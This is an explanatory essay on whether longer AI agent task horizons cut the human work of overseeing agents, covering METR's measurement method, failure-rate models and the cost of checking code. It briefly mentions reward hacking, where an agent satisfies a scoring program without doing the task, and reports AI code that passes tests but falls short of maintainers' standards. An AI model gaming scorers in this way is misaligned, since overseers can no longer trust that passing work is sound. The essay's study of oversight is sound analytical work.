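# Why longer AI agent task horizons may not reduce the work of human oversight

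## What does a task horizon measure, and what counts as oversight work?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses what to do next. Software companies use agents to write and change code, and AI companies also use them for research. People supervise this work by telling the agent what to do, correcting it when it goes wrong and deciding whether to accept the result. The time this takes limits how much a company gains from its agents.

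The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best public models had a horizon of about one hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

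Many people infer that supervision should shrink as horizons grow. If an agent can manage a day's work instead of only five-minute jobs, they reason, its manager need only check on it once a day instead of every five minutes. This inference assumes that a manager can leave an agent alone for the length of its horizon, that checking on agents makes up most of supervision, and that the amount of work people hand to agents stays the same.

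### How METR computes a horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which starts with about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

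METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, who co-wrote the paper, says METR chose this mean because some people take far longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

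According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent then attempts the same tasks, with six independent runs per task, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. METR's staff then review runs that look like reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The runs alone should take about a day, but with restarts and human review, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

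METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. For example, with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of four hours, the agent has a 20% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

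Task length is an unusual measure of difficulty. Most benchmarks get harder by asking questions that fewer people can answer, and models passed most people by that standard some time ago. Rein told AXRP that METR wanted to explain why models that solve olympiad mathematics still struggle with everyday errands. METR therefore times people who already have the relevant expertise. Because these people don't have to acquire that expertise during the task, their times measure something like the number of actions it requires, in Rein's tentative description.

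### Current values and their uncertainty

The starting point of about one hour is the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR estimated at 60 minutes (95% confidence interval: 32 to 106 minutes) when it enlarged its task suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 comes from newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The November update also added open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on those that call for judgment. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but this figure need not match METR's estimate because the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks. The seven-month doubling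 time that many articles still quote describes 2019 to early 2025.

The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. METR's note on the limits of the measure puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. If a factor of two held for the newest figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from about 13 to 54 hours. Earlier results were even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the suite then had few very long tasks and that many of their human times were guesses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May 2026 it was labelling every value above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, so it needed the newer tasks.

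*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ.

Doubling a time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks of two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five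 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Three misreadings

A 27-hour horizon refers to the human labour that an agent replaces, not to how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run also doesn't prove a long horizon. An agent could spend days on 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems, but METR would count that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. In the tasks METR has in mind, later steps depend on earlier ones, as when each fix to a complex program exposes a new fault. An agent-hour, meaning one hour of running time by one agent, is therefore not the same as an hour of human work replaced.

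A manager also cannot safely leave an agent alone for the length of its horizon, because the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly and hard to spot. The failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who cannot tell in advance which group a new task belongs to has to check the agent's work on every task.

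A more basic problem with reading the horizon as time without supervision is that none of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person, so the tests can't measure how much supervision an agent needs. METR accepts in its note that a three-year horizon would therefore leave open whether the agent could work for three years with no manager, or only with the feedback a human employee would get. The tests can run unattended because METR's staff have written clear instructions beforehand and a program scores the result afterwards. In ordinary work, whoever delegates the task has to do both jobs, and the horizon doesn't include the time they take.

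METR's tasks suit a newcomer because the instructions contain everything needed, whereas most professionals rely on what they already know about a project. It is therefore a third mistake to treat the horizon as a share of a job, as if eight hours meant that an agent could take over someone's working day. On a small set of changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knows the code between one and a half and five and a half hours.

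Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Inside AI companies, the gap between benchmark and practice seems wide even for research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work, and found the METR-style horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam, a commentator, estimated the METR-style horizons by converting scores from another capability index, so the ratios are rough, but errors of the size METR reports would not close the gap.

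According to METR's note, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions (points during a task at which a person corrects, redirects or unblocks it), but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human labour. This is an expert's expectation, not a measurement. If it is right, counting interventions will overstate how much human time a better agent saves.

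### Six kinds of oversight labour

METR says that converting horizons into time saved would require recording how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code by hand. Oversight labour, which is somewhat different, is the human time spent specifying, steering, approving, checking and repairing agents' work, and building the means to do so.

Suppose an online shop's software stores prices as decimal fractions, so invoices are sometimes a cent off. The owner wants every amount stored as a whole number of cents. An engineer new to the code would need about 16 hours to make this change. Instead, an agent makes it while one of the shop's engineers supervises. The times in this example are illustrative.

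The engineer starts by *specifying* the task (50 minutes), writing down which rounding rule the tax authority requires, that old invoices must stay exactly as issued, and what the finished change should do. Partway through, the agent reaches a discount module that keeps fractions of a cent on purpose and starts to strip them out. The engineer notices and redirects it, which is *steering* (20 minutes). The agent then needs permission to convert the live customer database. The engineer makes sure that a backup exists and lets the agent proceed. This is *approving* (10 minutes), which concerns an action that the agent has not yet taken and that may be hard to undo.

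*Checking* means deciding whether finished work is acceptable. The engineer reads the changes, runs the tests and compares a sample of invoices by hand (80 minutes). *Repairing* means fixing the faults found. The engineer sees in the sample that refunds now round the wrong way, and corrects the code (40 minutes). The last kind is *meta-work*, Anthropic's term for work on managing agents, such as writing standing instructions and building monitors. The engineer adds a permanent instruction that all amounts are whole cents, and sets up an automatic comparison of invoice totals for every later change (40 minutes).

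The engineer has spent four hours on a 16-hour task. Only the 20 minutes of steering match the idea of oversight as repeatedly coming back to the agent, so an agent that never needed steering would save a twelfth of those four hours. A better agent would probably also leave less to repair, but it would still need to learn about the tax rule and the old invoices from someone who knows the business. Whether it must ask before touching the live database depends on the shop's rules as much as on the agent's skill. The engineer can skip checking the result only if there is some other reason to trust it.

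OpenAI divides research work between people and AI in the same way as the shop. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still specify the work by setting research priorities, check it by judging which results to pursue, and approve it by deciding whether to deploy a system.

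Meta-work is harder to interpret than the other five. The invoice comparison takes 40 minutes once and may make every later change to the shop's prices quicker to check. A team that spends more time on meta-work this year may therefore be reducing its future oversight work, or it may have more agents to manage.

### Oversight per unit of work and total oversight

Oversight per unit of work is the hours of oversight labour divided by the hours a person would have needed to do the agents' work. For the shop's task, it is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25 hours of oversight per hour of work. Total oversight is that figure multiplied by the amount of work given to agents. Suppose the shop starts by giving its agents ten such tasks a month.

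| Situation | Work given to agents (human hours a month) | Oversight per hour of work | Total oversight (hours a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 160 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Better agents, same work | 160 | 0.125 | 20 |
| Better agents, three times the work | 480 | 0.125 | 60 |
| Agents kept for a few hard tasks | 80 | 0.40 | 32 |

Better agents halve the oversight that each hour of work needs. If the shop hands over the same amount of work as before, its engineers spend 20 fewer hours a month on oversight. If it hands over three times as much, they spend 20 more hours than they did at the start, even though each task takes less time to oversee. If the work doubles, their total oversight time stays the same. More generally, when oversight per unit of work falls by some factor, total oversight falls only if the work grows by less than that factor. In the last row, each hour of work needs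 more attention, but the engineers still spend less time overall.

A manager needs to know the oversight per unit to decide whether to give an agent one more task, and the total oversight to decide how many engineers to keep for reviewing. A survey that finds people spending more hours supervising agents than they did last year measures the total, so it cannot show whether each task has become easier or harder to oversee.

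The choice of unit can mislead too. If a new model does the same task in half the running time, oversight per agent-hour doubles even though the engineer spends just as long on oversight as before. Measuring oversight against the hours a human would need for the task avoids that problem, but the result then depends heavily on which human does it. The shop's task takes a newcomer 16 hours. An engineer who built the system might be eight times as fast, which is well within the range Kwa and colleagues found, and would finish in two hours. For that engineer, four hours of oversight is twice as long as doing the task by hand.

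## How often must someone step in when tasks get longer?

People usually explain why agents need watching on long tasks by saying that errors compound. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. For *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.37, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails on nearly two in three such tasks.

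Checking the work along the way limits how far an error can carry. Suppose an engineer reviews the work after every ten steps and corrects any error before the agent continues. Each group of ten steps is error-free about 90% of the time, so over 100 steps the engineer makes ten checks and finds about one error. The engineer cannot tell beforehand which check will find one.

### The half-life model

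Steps are hard to count, because one person's single step is another's five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with time. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a skilled person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, the hazard rate being the chance of failing in the next moment after getting this far. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. An isotope has a half-life, and an agent has a task length at which half its attempts succeed, which is its 50% horizon, *H*. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

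S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, because the agent has to get through both halves. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task, so it has only a 25% chance of finishing a 16-hour one.

The same formula shows how long an agent can run between checks. Let *r* be the chance of success that a manager insists on for each unchecked stretch, and *s* the longest stretch that meets it. Then 2^(−s/H) = r, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

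s = H × log₂(1/r)

This assumes the first two hours of a long task are as hard as a separate two-hour task. The table shows the formula's results for the horizon of about one hour that METR measured in March 2025 and the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

| Required chance of success per stretch | Stretch as a share of H | Stretch when H = 1 hour | Stretch when H = 27 hours |
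|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 9 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| 95% | 0.074 | 4.4 minutes | 2 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 52 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

An agent with a 27-hour horizon can therefore do about two hours of work between checks if the manager accepts a 5% risk, and 23 minutes if the manager accepts 1%. These times are how long the work would take a person. An agent that works five times as fast finishes a two-hour stretch in 24 minutes, so an engineer who wanted to check every stretch as it finished would have to do so more than twice an hour.

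### Longer horizons should mean fewer checks

In this model, the amount of work an agent can do between checks grows in proportion to its horizon. Suppose a company gives its agents work that would take a person 40 hours, and wants a 95% chance of success on each stretch between checks. Its engineers must check about 540 times if the horizon is one hour, but only 20 times if it is 27 hours. Interventions fall by the same proportion, because the agent makes an average of one fatal error for every 1.44 × *H* hours of work. That is one every 87 minutes with the one-hour horizon and one every 39 hours with the 27-hour horizon.

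Compounding therefore explains why some supervision remains necessary, since at any horizon some tasks are too long to leave unchecked. But it also predicts that the number of checks per unit of work will halve each time the horizon doubles. Oversight labour would stay high only if something else offset that drop, such as each check taking longer or companies handing over much more work.

Managers can easily miss the improvement if they count checks per task. At a one-hour horizon, a one-hour task must be split into 13 or 14 stretches for the agent to have a 95% chance of success on each. A 27-hour task at a 27-hour horizon needs the same number. If a team always gives its agents the longest tasks they can complete half the time, its engineers will check each task as many times as before, even though each task now contains 27 times as much work.

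Rising standards can also cancel the gain for a while. A company that moves its agents from prototypes to live payments might want 99% success per stretch instead of 95%, which makes each stretch about five times shorter. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would take eight or nine months to make up the difference. Ord used similar arithmetic in 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, to estimate that an agent's 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after its 50% horizon did. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the delay is a little under two years.

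### Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts

METR's published figures can be used to test the half-life model. If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Ord found the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to this prediction. METR's figures for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), fit less well, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 fit worst. In February 2026, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour. In March, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

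| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first published | 14 h 30 min | about 1 h | 4 h 40 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |

Even after the correction, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about ten times shorter than its 50% horizon, while the half-life model predicts that it would be three times shorter. A manager who used that model to estimate the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon would leave the agent alone for more than three times too long.

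Part of this gap comes from the logistic curve that METR fits. On this curve, the 80% horizon is *H* × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve (a smaller β) widens the gap. The curve puts the failure rate on very short tasks near zero, but agents occasionally fail them. METR explains that if an agent succeeds on only 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the whole curve can flatten, so that it crosses 80% too early and 50% too late. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The mistake that METR corrected in March had a similar effect, because the fitting program penalised steep curves.

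Errors in the human times widen the gap further. If METR underestimates how long a task takes people, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on easy work and lowers the 80% horizon. METR estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of the true length, and a researcher's guess within a factor of four. To correct for this noise, METR added more, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards. With the standard curve, this gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. Across the other curves METR tried, with and without the tasks it has made public, the gap ranged from about four to six times. METR cautions that the method is very uncertain, but Kwa and colleagues found the same range for earlier models. The half-life model is therefore probably too optimistic about high success rates, though by less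 than the tenfold figure suggests.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters more if it is growing. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, so a manager who needs reliable work gained much less than the headline twelvefold. But two findings suggest that the widening is mostly noise. Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times for the two horizons, 207 days at 50% and 204 at 80%. And when METR tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, a version with the same slope for every model did best. Neither finding settles what happens at 99%, the reliability an agent would need before most people stopped checking it. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

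### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, had changed his mind:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

This is the half-life model when *k* = 1. If *k* is below 1, the success rate falls faster at first and more slowly later. Every AI model in METR's data had a *k* below 1, most around 0.6. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

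The shorter tasks matter for checking. The unchecked stretch becomes *H* × (log₂(1/r))^(1/k), and for *H* = 27 hours and *k* = 0.6 it shrinks from two hours to 21 minutes at 95% success, and from 23 minutes to under a minute and a half at 99%. Ord warns that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence. The Weibull curve puts them at about a twentieth of what METR's logistic curve implies, and both curves fit the data about equally well. The stretch still grows in proportion to *H* as long as *k* stays the same, and Ord notes that *k* has changed little as models have improved. Checks per unit of work are therefore still forecast to fall, but from a much higher starting number.

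Ord read a *k* below 1 as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that horizon data cannot support this reading, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 20 hours. The agent then succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, that rate would imply 4% success on ten-hour tasks. The agent instead succeeds on 35% of them, nearly all from the easier half, so the risk appears to fall with time.

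Zhao proved that curves of this kind are equally compatible with a risk that rises during the task. An analysis by anonymous researchers, which Zhao discusses, used METR's repeated runs to allow for differences between tasks and found that the risk did rise. An engineer therefore can't tell from the horizon figures whether to check on the agent early or late in a task.

Zhao also tested the assumption behind the unchecked stretch, that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. The test used chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous number by one given number and adds another. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains eight times each, first with 24 steps and then extended to 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. A second model,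 gpt-oss-20b, showed a drop of 31.5 points when Zhao extended its chains from 48 steps to 96.

Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, and very little from producing more answers. These are small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of its size in a coding agent. But if coding agents show the same effect, the first two hours of a 27-hour job are riskier than a two-hour job, and the stretches in the table are too long. A team could avoid some of this by splitting the job into separate tasks with short instructions, but someone would have to do the splitting, which is also oversight labour.

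### Errors that agents repair themselves

The chance of success is *p*^*n* only if any wrong step ruins the task. Programmers fix most of their mistakes as they work, and agents can do this too, by running the code, seeing it fail and trying something else. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the number of steps it can complete half the time rises from 69 to 693.

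This is a good objection to predicting failure from raw error rates, but it applies less to the half-life model because METR scores only the final result. An agent that breaks something in the second hour and fixes it in the third still succeeds, so *H* already accounts for the errors an agent repairs.

How well agents recover is harder to establish. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs and concluded that newer models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the action that failed. Ord took the half-life model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly, and thought that people might do better. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their risk of failure per minute were constant, they would succeed on fewer than 1% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long (Ord's essay gives 6%, an arithmetical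 slip). They succeeded on over 20%. Ord noted that there may be a less interesting explanation, since the figures pool people of different ability. Pooling people flattens the curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

Recovery also depends on feedback. Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled when they got no clear signal of whether an action had worked, or had to seek out information. The online shop's agent can try again after breaking a test because it sees a failure message, but if it introduces a rounding error in refunds, the invoice still looks plausible and no message appears. As agents fix more of the errors they can see, a larger share of those left for people will probably be errors that produce no message, which may take longer to find.

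Recovery is one reason that small improvements per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) makes this argument. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 69 steps half the time. Raising accuracy to 99.5% doubles that to 138, and 99.9% raises it to 693. The agent would go from one-hour jobs to ten-hour jobs, but progress might seem to have stalled on a benchmark of single steps, where the gain would be less than one percentage point.

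The same sensitivity shortens an agent's horizon in unfamiliar surroundings. If accuracy drops from 99.9% to 99.5% because the company's code is old and badly documented, the horizon shrinks by four-fifths. A team therefore cannot base its checking schedule on METR's figures. The 33-fold gap that Naam estimated between METR-style horizons and OpenAI's internal ones would cut the two-hour stretch to under four minutes. A team would do better to estimate *H* from its own agents' failures, and OpenAI has taken a step in that direction by counting how often its staff intervene.

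### Can people tell where to look?

Every stretch calculated so far is an average over tasks. In the mixture described earlier, tasks with a one-hour half-life need a check about every four minutes for 95% success, while tasks with a 20-hour half-life need one about every hour and a half. An engineer who can tell the two kinds apart can skip most of the checks on the easier tasks.

Failures cluster by task. On many tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed, which is typical of METR's data. According to Zhao, when agents attempted the same METR task several times, all the attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if failures were independent. Running a failed task again therefore often won't help, so a person has to step in.

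When failures cluster, people save work only if they can recognise the risky tasks in advance. Suppose agents complete 100 tasks and fail at 20, and the company will tolerate one uncaught failure. If its engineers can't tell which tasks are likely to have failed, they must check about 95 to catch 19 of the 20 failures. If they know that all the failures are among 30 tasks involving refunds, they need to check at most 30, which cuts their checks by about two-thirds without any change in the agents' horizon.

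The agent's own confidence might serve the same purpose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. The study ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that require web browsing and handling files. The study also used 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds.

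Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But calibration alone doesn't help an engineer choose what to check. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for picking out the failures. To be useful for this, its confidence has to be higher on the successes than on the failures. Newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench, but not on the more open-ended GAIA tasks, where some of the latest were worse. For now, an engineer has more reason to rely on an agent's doubts in structured work than in open-ended work, where checking is probably also harder.

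Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability improves more slowly than average accuracy. Their overall reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings. Across models released over 24 months, the score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

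This is less alarming than it sounds because of how they measure consistency. They ran each task five times and scored it as (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. A model that goes from never completing a task to usually completing it therefore gets a lower consistency score, although most users would prefer the improved model. The change still makes more work for the person supervising. People soon learn not to delegate a task that the agent always fails, but they will want to delegate one that it completes four times in five, and they will have to check the result each time.

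A good record on similar work does not make it safe to skip the check either. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five equivalent ways, for example changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Most models coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when only the wording changed. The latest models handled rewording modestly better. An engineer who has watched an agent handle a request correctly ten times may therefore know less than it seems about how the agent will respond when a colleague words the request differently.

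## How long does it take to check a longer piece of work?

In the half-life model, a longer horizon means fewer checks, but each one covers more work. Whether people also spend fewer hours checking depends on how long they take to decide whether a finished piece of work is acceptable, and on how that time grows with the length of the piece.

### Why some work is cheap to check

Checking takes people little time when someone has stated in advance exactly what counts as success and a machine can test for it. If a proof is written for a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, a mathematician only has to read the theorem and its definitions and make sure they express the intended claim. This is true whether the proof is one page or millions of lines. Test suites do a similar job for software by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers.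 Once engineers have written the tests, running them takes almost none of their time, but the tests cover only the behaviour they thought of.

A research design is much harder to check. Suppose an agent proposes a two-year trial of whether a drug slows memory loss. A reviewer can confirm the sample-size calculation in minutes, but needs far longer to decide whether the chosen memory test would pick up a small change, or whether a different trial would answer the question for half the money. To decide this, the reviewer has to know the literature and think up alternatives, which is most of the work of designing the trial.

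Legal strategy is similarly hard to check. A partner who reviews an agent's plan for a lawsuit has to look for arguments the plan leaves out, which means researching the case again. The partner can't use the verdict to judge the plan, because it comes too late to help and even a good strategy sometimes loses.

### How checking time grows with length

A simple formula covers the range between these cases:

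C(t) = c · t^a

Here *t* is the length of the piece of work in hours of skilled human time, *C* is the time it takes to check, and *c* is the time it takes to check a one-hour piece. The exponent *a* sets how fast checking time grows, so doubling the length of the work multiplies the checking time by 2^*a*.

With *a* = 0, checking takes the same time however long the work is. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a program faster without changing its output. An engineer runs the old and new versions on a stored set of inputs, confirms that the outputs match and compares the running times. This takes 15 minutes whether the agent did two hours' worth of work or 27. But someone first had to assemble the stored inputs, and that time is also oversight labour.

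With *a* = 1, checking time grows in proportion to the length of the work. Suppose a law firm asks an agent to summarise contracts, and a lawyer compares each summary with the original. One hour of work covers four contracts, which the lawyer checks in 15 minutes. A 27-hour job covers 108 contracts and takes six hours and 45 minutes to check. The lawyer could check just a sample of the summaries, but the firm would then have to accept some undetected errors.

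The exponent can also exceed 1 if the parts of a job affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 20 parts form 190. The table is based on the assumption that a one-hour piece always takes 15 minutes to check.

| *a* | Time to check a 27-hour piece | Checking per hour of work | Change in checking per hour of work when pieces double in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 33 seconds | falls by half |
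| 0.5 | 1 hour 18 minutes | 2.9 minutes | falls by 29% |
| 1 | 6 hours 45 minutes | 15 minutes | none |
| 1.2 | 13 hours | 29 minutes | rises by 15% |

In the half-life model, the stretch of work between checks grows in proportion to the horizon. If each stretch is *s* hours long, an hour of work needs 1/*s* checks. Each check takes *c* · *s*^*a*, so checking takes *c* · *s*^(*a*−1) per hour of work. When *a* is 0, a 27-fold longer horizon cuts checking time 27-fold, and when *a* is 0.5, it cuts it about fivefold. When *a* is 1, it saves no checking time, because one long check takes as long as the 27 short ones it replaces. Better tools could still save time by lowering *c*, but that is separate from lengthening the horizon.

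Estimating *a* would require records of how long reviewers spend on pieces of work of different lengths, and hardly any seem to exist. The closest studies compare automatic tests of software with human review.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 examined 18 real issues (requested changes) from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored its code automatically, using the tests from the human solutions, which the agent had not seen. METR's staff also scored some of the agent's changes holistically, by judging whether a project could accept them without substantial further work.

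The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. Of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand, four passed the tests, and none was ready to merge into the project's main code. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests did not reveal.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an agent's change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough. They also leave out part of the job. METR's reviewers could compare the agent's code with a finished human solution, but someone who has delegated a task has no such solution and must find the faults before fixing them.

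These results describe an early-2025 model with basic tools, working on two projects with unusually high standards. METR ran a larger test in March 2026, reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code with tests. The pull requests came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

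METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by the human rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem.

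Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes on these issues when success meant passing the tests, but only about eight minutes when it meant writing code that maintainers would merge. A team that wants mergeable code but schedules its checks using the test-based horizon will leave the agent alone about six times too long. The exact ratio is uncertain because the issues cover a narrow range of lengths.

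METR does not conclude that agents cannot pass review. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems. Later models also moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the leading model at each date.

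Neither study gives an estimate of *a*. The March study could have, because maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, but METR's write-up reports neither. The August repair times are averages over tasks of different lengths, so they don't show how repair time changes with task length. The human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines in August and about 17 in March, and reviewers accepted none of the AI's changes in August but a good share in March. Longer changes may well give reviewers more to object to, but the models, projects and reviewers also differed, so the comparison is only a hint. For now, any value of *a* is an assumption about a particular kind of work.

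### Work that only people can score

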